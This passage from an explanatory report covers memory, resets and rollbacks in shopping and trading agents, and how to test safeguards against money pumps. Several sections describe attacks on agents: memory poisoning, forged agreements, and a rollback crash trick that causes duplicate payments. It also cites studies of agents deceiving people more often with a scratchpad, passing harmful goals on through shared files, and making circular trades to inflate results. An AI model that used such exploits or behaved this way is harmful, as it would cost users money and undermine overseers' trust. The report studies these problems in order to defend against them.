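A seller's remark that "the owner might take $120" could therefore turn into a note that the owner accepts $120. This is another reason to keep agreements in a database. Only ordinary code should write to it, and only after the required confirmations arrive. The agent can use its notes to decide what to ask about, but it can't make a payment or keep a promise based on a note alone.

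This still leaves the agent's record of the user's preferences open to attack. Suppose an attacker adds a false entry to the notes saying that the user now prefers evening flights. The agent may pay $15 to switch, and every record of the switch will be accurate. If the attacker can change the entry again, the agent may pay another $15 to switch back. A fixed price list prevents these losses only if the attacker can't edit it, so changes to the list need the same protection as agreements.

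### Genuine records of dishonest deals

Suppose a seller describes a three-year-old bicycle as new, and the agent agrees to pay $400 for it. The seller signs the agreement, the user approves it, and the log preserves it. The record passes every check because the parties did make this agreement. An agent that keeps its agreements might then pay $400 for a bicycle worth $200.

The record is more useful if it includes the seller's exact description of the bicycle. The agent can then compare the two and show that it agreed because of a false statement, which is a fair reason to release it from the deal. Without the description, the record contains only a price and a signature, and both support the seller.

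A money pump doesn't require a false statement, so every record of it may be genuine. The agent can see from those records what it gave up, but it still needs the cycle check or the rejected-option rule to refuse the last trade.

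## What memory costs and what resets protect

An agent that erases its memory after every session can't carry a forged entry into the next one. It also has less to store and less private information to leak. But it may no longer recognise a money pump, so a designer has to weigh these benefits against the losses that forgetting allows.

### The running costs

The simplest way to give an agent a memory is to send the model its whole history with every request. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with nine others on histories of about 360,000 tokens. Answering a question from the full history took about 38 seconds. Mem0, which condenses a history into short facts in advance, answered in less than 0.1 seconds.

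Building such a store also takes time. On the researchers' own hardware, Mem0 took four hours in total to handle five histories and 300 questions, while Letta, which lets the model manage its own memory, took more than 14. A plain keyword index finished in 16 minutes, used about an eighth of Mem0's energy and answered more questions correctly than Mem0 (47% against 32%). However, keyword search does badly when a question uses different words from the original text.

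Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, calculated the cost of using a history of about 100,000 tokens at GPT-5-mini's prices. Sending the full history costs 2.7 cents for the first question and about 0.4 cents for each later one, because the provider discounts repeated text. A store of extracted facts costs about 4.4 cents to build and 0.13 cents per question, so its total cost becomes lower at around the tenth question. However, the store gave correct answers to only 49% of questions, compared with 82% for the full history. In one case, a user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the store still listed two. An agent could miss a flight change in the same way.

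A $15 rebooking fee would pay for more than 11,000 questions to the fact store. A trade record costs even less to search, because ordinary code can search it without calling a model. If each entry takes 500 bytes, 10,000 offers fit into 5 megabytes. The general-purpose systems that Omri and colleagues measured needed about 7 to 62 megabytes for a million tokens of history, and none deletes anything by default.

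Slow memory writes are a bigger problem for a trading agent. When Omri and colleagues started a new session every five seconds without waiting for the memory to catch up, five systems answered questions from memory that was at least one session old. An exploiter could use this delay to offer the soured apple (A⁻) before the agent has recorded giving up the apple (A). The program should therefore save each entry before it completes the trade.

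### Copying old mistakes

A longer memory can also make an agent worse at its job, because agents tend to copy what they did before in similar situations. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on three agents running GPT-4o-mini. One agent, which answered questions about medical records, got 17% right with a fixed set of 100 correct examples. It got 13% right when it saved every attempt as a further example, and 39% when it saved only its correct attempts. A driving agent showed the same pattern, but saving everything made almost no difference for an agent that detects network attacks.

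A shopping agent could have the same problem. Suppose it pays $5 for a pointless seat swap and makes a note that small fees for seat swaps are fine. Because of the note, it pays again the next time, and its log now contains two payments that seem to support the note. If the user deletes the note, the agent may read the log and write the same note again.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared agents that stored the lessons they drew from experience with agents that stored only the raw record of each task and its outcome, drew new lessons from it when needed, and then discarded them. Discarding the lessons worked better in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points. In a simulated online shop, it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 34% to 46% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 47% to 54%. It doesn't remove the problem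 completely, because a raw record still includes actions that bad lessons caused. But it is a good reason to store an agent's trades and discard the lessons it draws from them.

Deleting old entries can also help. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting rarely used entries cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 entries to 302 without making it less accurate. But the same policy would be a mistake for refusals, because an agent may need to remember only once that it gave up the morning flight, perhaps months later, when the airline offers it back for a fee.

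### Privacy and deletion

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) warns that agents may remember things their users want forgotten. Someone could use a household robot's memory to spy on the family, a company could mine its agents' memories for commercial information, and a government could demand access to them. A shopping agent's trade record would be valuable to all three because it shows what someone buys, what they turn down and how much they will pay.

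The law sometimes requires deletion. Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The organisation must do so without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them. Exceptions include data that the organisation needs to bring or defend a legal claim.

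Suppose Nadia has collected her bicycle and asks the company that runs the seller's agent to erase her details. The company may have grounds to keep some of them while a dispute about the sale is still possible. After that, it can erase her name and address without weakening the agent's main defences, which rely only on records of the goods and prices.

The choice is harder when a user wants their own record deleted, because the agent then forgets which options it has turned down. The company could suggest keeping only the short list of best rejected options, which reveals much less than a full log. If the user wants that list deleted too, the agent should explain what protection they will lose and then delete it.

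A deletion also has to reach everything the agent derived from the original entry, such as summaries and search indexes. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that tracks these connections. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score hardly changed. Keeping one entry per offer similarly lets the user delete one without damaging the rest.

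### What a full reset gives

A full reset returns the agent to a state that its designer chose and can inspect. If the agent behaves strangely, a new session from that state can help show whether the cause was the model and its instructions or something the agent picked up later.

After memory poisoning, a reset removes the false entries without anyone having to find them, but only if it covers every place where they could survive. In a study reported by Lin and colleagues, agents learned new skills from their earlier work. Removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing everything the agents had later derived from those skills restored more, but not all of it. In another experiment, agents with harmful goals could pass them on to later agents through memory, and some used shared files when the researchers switched the memory off. A reset that leaves the agent's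 files in place may therefore be less effective than it seems.

Resets also keep customers' information separate. An agent that starts afresh with each customer can't tell one what another was willing to pay. Giving each customer a separate memory can also prevent such leaks. In tests with invented users that Lin and colleagues describe, a shared memory leaked one user's information to another. Separate stores stopped the leak, as did checking who owned an entry before using it.

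Finally, some tests rely on the agent not recalling earlier ones.

### Agents designed to forget

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that there are often good reasons to build a computer program that forgets, even though storage is cheap. One is privacy. For example, a driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store information about that person. Another is limited computing power. The first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em ignored unimportant details of earlier play, which left room for a more detailed model of the current situation. Some agents are also forgetful because of how they run. For example, an agent may run as several copies that can't see what the others have learned.

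Forgetting can make new deals possible. Suppose an agent wants to buy a market report. It won't pay before reading the report, but after reading it, it no longer needs to pay. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest that the agent could read the report inside secure hardware and then either pay or forget what it read. The seller can check in advance that the hardware is running the promised program. Their model uses an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories, though the player still knows they took it. They also argue that forgetting past offers can speed up bargaining, because neither side can then hold out to build a reputation for toughness.

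An agent that may face a money pump should not forget everything about a negotiation, because a reputation for sticking to refusals is useful. It could forget the contents of the market report but still record that it turned the report down at $50, which would protect the seller's secret and preserve the refusal. However, researchers have found ways to extract information from secure hardware.

Besides privacy, DeChant is concerned about deception. An agent that remembers what it did and what it told people can keep up a more complicated deception. In one experiment DeChant cites, GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence, because a scratchpad for a single task is quite different from years of memories. DeChant also expects memory to make agents less predictable. A household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from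 a neighbour might later walk into the neighbour's flat to get some, without understanding that the owner had asked first.

DeChant would still let agents have memory. A good record lets people see what an agent did and work out why. People can also withhold an agent's own history from it more easily than they can hide facts it can look up online. DeChant recommends that people be able to read, add and delete an agent's memories and separate them from the rest of the system, and that the agent itself be unable to edit them.

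### What a reset takes away

Suppose an agent in the two-trade pump with the apple and the orange accepts every trade that its preferences and rules permit. If it loses its memory after every trade, it swaps the apple for the orange, forgets the apple, and pays $1 to swap back, so it loses $50 in 100 trades. If it keeps its list of rejected options, it makes the first swap, refuses the second, and loses nothing.

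Resetting the agent every night slows the pump. On Monday, the agent swaps the apple for the orange, and its list protects it for the rest of the day. On Tuesday the list is empty, so the agent pays $1 for the apple. It won't take the orange back that day, because it would then have the same orange as in the morning and $1 less. On Wednesday it has forgotten this and takes the orange. The exploiter gets one swap per reset and $1 every two resets, which comes to about $180 a year with nightly resets and $26 with weekly ones. A designer can compare these figures with what the resets are worth. An agent that uses a fixed price list loses nothing on either schedule, as long as the price list survives the resets.

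A reset also wipes out private plans and promises, such as the one to hold the bicycle for Nadia.

Forgetting can make it hard for an agent to coordinate with itself. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle, forgets which one, and has to choose again before kicking. She can score only if both choices are the same and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she always chooses left, the goalkeeper can jump left. If she tosses a coin each time, her choices differ half the time. An agent that haggles over several sessions also needs to be both consistent and unpredictable, which is hard if it forgets its own secret price.

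### Reopening a pump with a rollback

A rollback returns an agent to an older saved state rather than an empty one. Developers use rollbacks to recover from crashes and mistakes. A rollback may be more useful to an exploiter than a full reset, because it can remove one refusal and leave the rest of the memory looking normal.

For example, the traveller's agent swaps the morning flight for the evening one and refuses to pay $15 to change back. Someone then restores the agent's memory from before the swap. The agent checks with the airline, sees that it holds the evening flight, and finds its list of rejected flights empty. When the airline repeats its offer, the agent may well pay the $15. Anyone who can restore an older memory can therefore make the agent vulnerable again to a money pump it had blocked.

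The restored memory in this example is a perfect copy, but the flights did not revert with it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems for saving and restoring agents. Some restore the agent's conversation and progress, some its files, and some the whole virtual computer it runs on. In one example, an agent removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. A rollback then restores the infected files but leaves the scan result in place, so the agent releases the malware as safe. Similarly, a trading agent could keep a note that an offer passed the cycle check but lose its record of the trades that would now make the offer fail.

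*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory system that, after a rollback, lets the agent read only what was in the older version. A user would want this after an attack on the agent's memory, but an exploiter would also want it after a refusal, because the agent could no longer read that it had refused.

An exploiter may be able to reset an agent's memory without having access to it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. Bob controls the service that confirms receipts. After the payment goes through, he sends back a faulty reply that crashes the agent, and the program automatically restores it to its state just before the payment. The agent then pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the duplicate as a new payment. In a simulation with Qwen3-32B, the agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore and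 in none of the 10 without one. A seller could presumably use the same trick to make an agent forget a free swap.

Zheng and colleagues also gave a restored agent a single-use approval that it had already used. The agent could use the approval again when the server checked only the signature, but not when the server kept its own list of used approvals, because rolling back the agent doesn't change the server's list.

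Researchers have paid little attention to such risks. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. Lin and colleagues sensibly propose that a restored memory should respect every deletion and change of access made since the backup, and that the audit log should never be rolled back. Otherwise, restoring a backup could bring back Nadia's deleted address. It would make sense to treat trades, refusals and promises the same way. After restoring the notes, the program should add back everything that a trusted log shows has happened since the backup.

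### Resetting only part of the memory

A designer can get some of the benefits of a reset and still keep some protection against money pumps. The next table compares a full reset with four compromises. The last column assumes the $1 gap pump and an agent that otherwise follows the rejected-option rule.

| Policy | Known starting state | Recovery after poisoning | Customers kept apart | Repeatable tests | Loss to the pump |
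|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | $1 every two resets |
| Erase notes, keep a verified trade record | Apart from the record | If the record is clean | With one record each | With a blank record | None |
| Let each entry expire after 90 days | No | Slow | No | No | About $2 a year |
| Erase everything, keep a $10 fee counter at the bank | Apart from the money left | Yes | With one card each | With a test card | At most $10 |
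| Erase the agent's memory, let the user hold the log | Apart from the log | If the log is clean | Yes | With a blank log | None, while the agent can read the log |

Erasing the notes but keeping the trade record fits Wang and colleagues' results quite well, and it removes most of the places where an attacker can hide a false claim. The program can check completed trades against outside records, but it usually has only its own log of the trades it refused.

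Expiry keeps storage small and limits how long private details are kept, but it preserves few of the other benefits of a reset. The exploiter has to wait 90 days between swaps, which would hardly be worth it at $1 a lap. But if the gap in the agent's preferences is wide enough for a $200 fee, the same schedule could cost the user about $400 a year. It would be better to keep refusals for longer when the possible loss is larger.

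A counter kept at the bank survives both resets and rollbacks, and it reveals almost nothing about what the user buys. But it only limits the loss and doesn't help the agent remember a promise.

Letting the user hold the log comes closest to DeChant's recommendations, provided that the agent can only add entries through the program that carries out its trades. The company running the agent also has less data to leak or erase. But users lose their phones and restore old backups, which could accidentally make the agent vulnerable to a money pump again. A business would have to keep the log for its own agent, preferably under the control of someone who can't also reset the agent.

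For most shopping agents, it seems best to erase the notes regularly, give the user control of a small trade record, and keep a fee cap at the bank in case the record fails. The record should include the preferences that the agent uses to judge trades. If those exist only in the notes, a reset could leave the agent knowing which flights it has turned down but not which ones the user prefers.

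## Testing whether the safeguards work

A safeguard against money pumps is worth its drawbacks only if the agent would otherwise lose money to them. Before testing one, a designer should check how today's language models make choices and whether anyone has shown that their inconsistencies cost money.

### How often models choose in circles

Preference cycles seem to become rarer as models grow. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the chance of a cycle among three randomly sampled outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models.

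Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found few cycles. They had 12 models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk, with a new session for every question. Four models scored a perfect 1 for transitivity, and the lowest scorer, Claude 4.5 Haiku, got 0.857. But when the two investments were identical, several of the same models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose almost entirely by position.

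Buchanan and Foster note that a bias towards the first option listed does no harm when the options are identical, and they cancelled it out by asking each question in both orders before they looked for cycles. A seller has no reason to do that. If an agent leans towards the first of two similar flights, a seller can always list the one with a small fee first.

Models' moral choices look less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short scenes, each showing a violation of a different moral principle, and asked which was worse. The scenes covered seven principles, and testing each model at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation gave 60 sets of choices. The model's choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets, but in only eight did the model follow its ranking at least 90% of the time on every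 pair.

This is much better than chance, because random answers to the 21 pairs in a set would form a ranking only about once in 400 tries. It is also closer to the 1% figure than it looks. Each set of seven options contains 35 sets of three. If each of those had an independent 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of the sets of seven would contain at least one cycle, and an exploiter needs only one. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so a shopping agent that reasons before it buys may do better. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study in which models that used more reasoning violated fewer of the standard conditions on rational preference.

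A model may also have several rankings of the same options. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people in a moral dilemma. In the dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around one ranking couldn't explain such cycles, and a mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted the answers better.

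An agent that used one of its rankings per session could be consistent within each session and still complete a money pump. It might rank C first on Monday, B first on Wednesday and A first on Friday, and so would make all three trades of the standard pump. Chawla and colleagues didn't test whether a ranking lasts for a whole session, but a designer easily could.

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that, in an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the models chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked for prices separately. An exploiter might be able to use this pattern. For example, an agent might price a safe sales lead at $200 and a risky one at $240, but prefer the safe one in a straight choice. An exploiter could sell it the risky lead for $240, swap that for the safe lead,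 and buy the safe lead back for $200, making $40. This works only if the agent would also buy at the price it quotes for selling.

Inconsistent probabilities can also cost money. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about overlapping events in the stock market, one question per session. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38% to a small rise, and 82% to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78%. Someone betting against the models' answers could guarantee a profit of 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, depending on the model.

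Most of this evidence comes from asking models questions, not from having them trade, so it shows weaknesses rather than actual losses. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues went further in 2025 by showing how to build money pumps and Dutch books from models' inconsistent answers.

### Gaps that models hide or fill

Experiments that force a model to pick one of two options can't reveal a preferential gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also allowed the answers "equal" and "depends". When asked to state their preferences, 24 models gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Such an answer could mean indifference or a gap, and an experimenter can test which by making one option slightly cheaper and asking again.

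Models also tend to fill gaps in other people's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models compared bundles using someone's stated preferences. They were right every time when those preferences settled the comparison. When the preferences didn't settle it, the correct answer was "can't decide", but the models almost never gave it. A designer who tells an agent that the user can't rank two flights should therefore check that the agent doesn't rank them anyway.

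### Losing money without going in a circle

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still make bad deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had nine models haggle over real products for up to 30 rounds. When GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models sold to DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, they received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to a copy of itself. When they bought from it, they paid 1% to 2% more. Some buyers paid more than the list price after telling the seller their budget. The models are old, but any customer whose agent is weaker than the shop's still faces this problem.

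Knowing what the other side wants doesn't necessarily help a negotiator. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle. Earlier studies, going back to 2017, had mostly measured the deals models reached, but this one also examined how the models used information while negotiating. Giving the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities lowered the seller's average result by 0.044 on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal), and raised the buyer's by 0.069. The seller understood what the buyer wanted but mostly used this to accommodate the buyer. Making both sides write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient, and more negotiations failed.

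A trade record could fail in the same way. An agent might read that a seller usually follows a free swap with a paid one, correctly predict the paid offer, and accept the free swap anyway. A test should therefore score the agent's trades rather than its explanations.

The test should also separate bargaining losses from losses to a pump. If the agent pays $230 for a bicycle that the seller would have sold for $200, it loses $30 through poor bargaining. It hasn't given up anything better, so remembering its past trades wouldn't have prevented the loss. The easiest way to separate the two is to fix all prices in the test, so that the agent can only accept or refuse.

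### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given an agent memory and then tried to money-pump it. The closest is *LiveMACE* (2026), which ran pairs of trading accounts under identical market conditions, one with persistent memory and one without. In a flat market, the Grok-4.20 account with memory was $222 ahead at one point, on a balance of about $10,000, because rules it had saved earlier held it back from trading. Memory also made Qwen3-Max more cautious, but in a rising market, so the account with memory earned 0.33% while the one without earned 6.83%.

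These agents weren't facing a money pump, but a shopping agent with memory might become too cautious in the same way, so a test has to count the good offers the agent refuses. Project Vend doesn't provide the missing evidence either, because Anthropic changed the shop's model, records and management between its two phases.

### Finding a pump in purchase records

A designer can look for signs of trouble in an agent's ordinary purchases before building a test. In 2011, Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed an index for this purpose. It gives the amount an exploiter could extract from a circle of purchases as a share of what the buyer spent on them:

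MPI = Σₖ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σₖ pₖ · xₖ

Here xₖ is a basket of goods, pₖ is the list of prices when the agent bought it, and the basket after the last one is the first. The agent that bought apples and oranges in the more expensive order spent $5 in each of two weeks, and in each week the other basket would have cost $4. The index is therefore

($1 + $1) / ($5 + $5) = 20%

The index covers only purchases that contradict each other, meaning the agent chose each basket when it could have afforded the next one, and at least one of those alternatives was cheaper. The total money pump of Lanier and colleagues also covers some purchases that don't contradict each other. Suppose an agent buys two bags of coffee at $3 each and, a week later, one bag at $2. The index excludes these purchases because the agent spent only $2 in the second week, when two bags would have cost $4. But the agent spent $8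 in all, and buying one bag in the first week and two in the second would have cost $7, so the total money pump is $1.

The total is also easier to compute than the index for a long log. Echenique and colleagues had 26 observations per household, which allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles for the index.

Neither measure proves that anyone exploited the agent. Echenique and colleagues studied the grocery purchases of 494 American households over two years and found that 396 households made contradictory choices. The typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 on average monthly food spending of $213, and errors in the recorded prices could have explained it. An agent with a similar score may be working from imperfect data.

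Researchers who test language models often use an older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, which shows how far the buyer's budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models scored significantly higher on it than simulated random choices. However, Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link in a cycle of choices. Echenique and colleagues give an example of three purchases that get a perfect score even though an exploiter could take almost everything the buyer spent. The money pump index also has a drawback. Andrews points out that it can jump after a tiny change in what the agent buys.

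### Four versions of the same agent

A direct test would run one agent in four versions, with the same model, instructions and goods:

| Version | What it can consult besides the current offer and its holdings |
|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing |
| Free-text memory | Notes that it writes for itself |
| Trade record | Every past offer, refusal, trade and promise |
| Fixed rule | A price list that ordinary code enforces |

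*Agentic Trading* (2026) argues that a trading agent's model should be able to read the record of the agent's current state, but that only the trading environment should update it. The test should handle the trade record the same way, or the agent's errors in writing it will affect the result. This version is worth testing both with the model reading the record and deciding for itself, and with code applying the rejected-option rule and blocking forbidden trades. If only the code prevents the money pump, the record contains the right information but the model isn't using it.

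The designer should give the agent its preferences rather than rely on the model's own. If the model ranks all the goods consistently, every version may avoid the standard pump, and the test won't show whether memory helps. The three laptops work well, with the two-out-of-three rule for cyclic preferences and the all-three rule for gaps. A third group should have a complete ranking as a check, since it shouldn't lose anything to either of the simple pumps. Before trading starts, the designer should offer each pair in both orders to see whether the agent follows the preferences it was given.

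Each version then faces the same mixture of situations:

| Situation | What happens in the test |
|---|---|
| Short cycle | An exploiter runs the gap pump or the standard pump, sometimes in one session and sometimes over several |
| Padded cycle | The exploiter adds harmless swaps until the first trade drops out of the memory window |
| Split identities | A new account makes each offer |
| Forged agreement | A false promise arrives by email or appears in the agent's stored records |
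| Mid-run reset | The program erases the agent's memory after the first swap, or restores an older copy |
| Honest offers | Sellers offer free upgrades, fair exchanges and genuine promises |

The honest offers have to resemble the dishonest ones. If only exploiters charge a fee for changing back, an agent can pass the test by refusing every fee. Some honest offers should therefore include a fee, such as $15 to return to the morning flight after the user's meeting has moved.

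It takes about 50 independent runs each with and without a safeguard to show with reasonable confidence that the safeguard cuts a coin-tossing agent's losses to the gap pump from one run in four to one in 20. Even if the protected agent never loses in 50 runs, its true rate of loss could still be as high as 6%. Three hundred runs without a loss would lower that limit to 1%.

### Five scores

An agent can do perfectly on any one of the following measures and still be useless:

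| Measure | Definition | How a useless agent gets a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per 100 trades | Money lost to pumps for every 100 trades offered | It refuses everything |
| Laps before detection | Full laps completed before the agent flags or blocks the pump | It flags every offer |
| Honest gains refused | Share of the value of honest offers that the agent turns down | It accepts everything |
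| Genuine promises kept | Share of real promises that the agent keeps when they fall due | It honours every record |
| Forged promises honoured | Share of false promises that the agent acts on | It ignores every record |

Losses should be measured per trade offered, including trades the agent refuses. Suppose an agent refuses 98 out of 100 offers and loses a total of $1 on the other two. It loses $1 per 100 trades offered but $50 per 100 trades completed, and the second figure makes a very cautious agent look reckless.

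Average detection time can be misleading if it leaves out runs in which the agent never notices the pump. Suppose the agent detects the pump after one lap in five runs and fails to detect it within 20 laps in another five. The average for the successful runs is one lap, which hides the five failures. It is better to report that the agent detected the pump in half the runs and took one lap in each of those.

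### What would count for and against memory

Suppose, with invented figures, that three versions get the following results per 100 trades offered:

| Version | Honest gains | Pump losses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | $30 | $12 | $18 |
| Trade record | $27 | $1 | $26 |
| Price list | $15 | $0 | $15 |

This would be good evidence for the trade record, which costs the user $3 in gains from honest trades but saves $11 in pump losses. The price list stops every pump but makes the agent reject too many good offers.

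Forged agreements could reverse the result. If a forged promise leads the agent with the record to give away a $200 bicycle once in every 1,000 trades, the loss averages $20 per 100 trades. Its net gain falls to $6, and the agent without memory does better. Keeping genuine promises also has some value to the user, which the designer would need to estimate.

An agent with a record may lose less only because the longer prompt made it more cautious, and not because it used the information in the record. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt can make models' probabilities ten times more inconsistent. To check, the designer can give the agent a record of the same length from a different run. If the agent refuses just as many trades with the wrong record, its own record wasn't what protected it. The designer can also use the padded cycle, which should exploit an agent that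 relies on its record only once the original option has dropped out of the memory window.

Memory would look unnecessary if a fixed rule stopped as many pumps as memory did and let through as many honest gains. It would look harmful if the agent lost more to forgeries than it saved by remembering its trades. If free-text notes did no better than no memory while the trade record worked well, that would be evidence against the notes, not against memory in general.

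### How a test can mislead

Averages can make an inconsistent agent look consistent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had clear and very similar moral rankings. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the scenes changed the model's ranking or made a cycle appear or disappear. For three of the models, the averaged ranking matched none of its rankings from the individual sets. A trading test should likewise report each run separately, because an average loss of $2 could mean that the agent loses $2 every time or that it loses $100 in one run out of 50.

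Position bias can look like a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent always takes the first flight on the list. If the designer shows each pair of flights equally often in both orders, the agent picks each flight half the time, and a $1 discount doesn't change that rate. The agent seems unable to rank the flights, even though a seller who controls the order can predict every choice.

Circular trades can appear in the log without an exploiter. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents under pressure to meet targets set up circular trades themselves, much like companies that inflate their sales figures. The test should therefore include some runs with only honest sellers. It should also not reward the agent for the number of deals it makes, because the agent might then make circular trades willingly.

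Models have probably been trained on text about money pumps, so one that recognises the pattern in three contracts called A, B and C may refuse the last trade without consulting its memory. Realistic goods and renamed products make this less likely. A safeguard that stops a fixed script may still fail against someone who knows how it works, as some of the defences against forged records did. At least some runs should therefore use an exploiter that knows the agent's rules and adapts to its refusals.

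Finally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of tests of models' preferences depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. An agent that passed with laptops may fail with flights, or after its developer installs a new model, so the designer should repeat the test after each such change.
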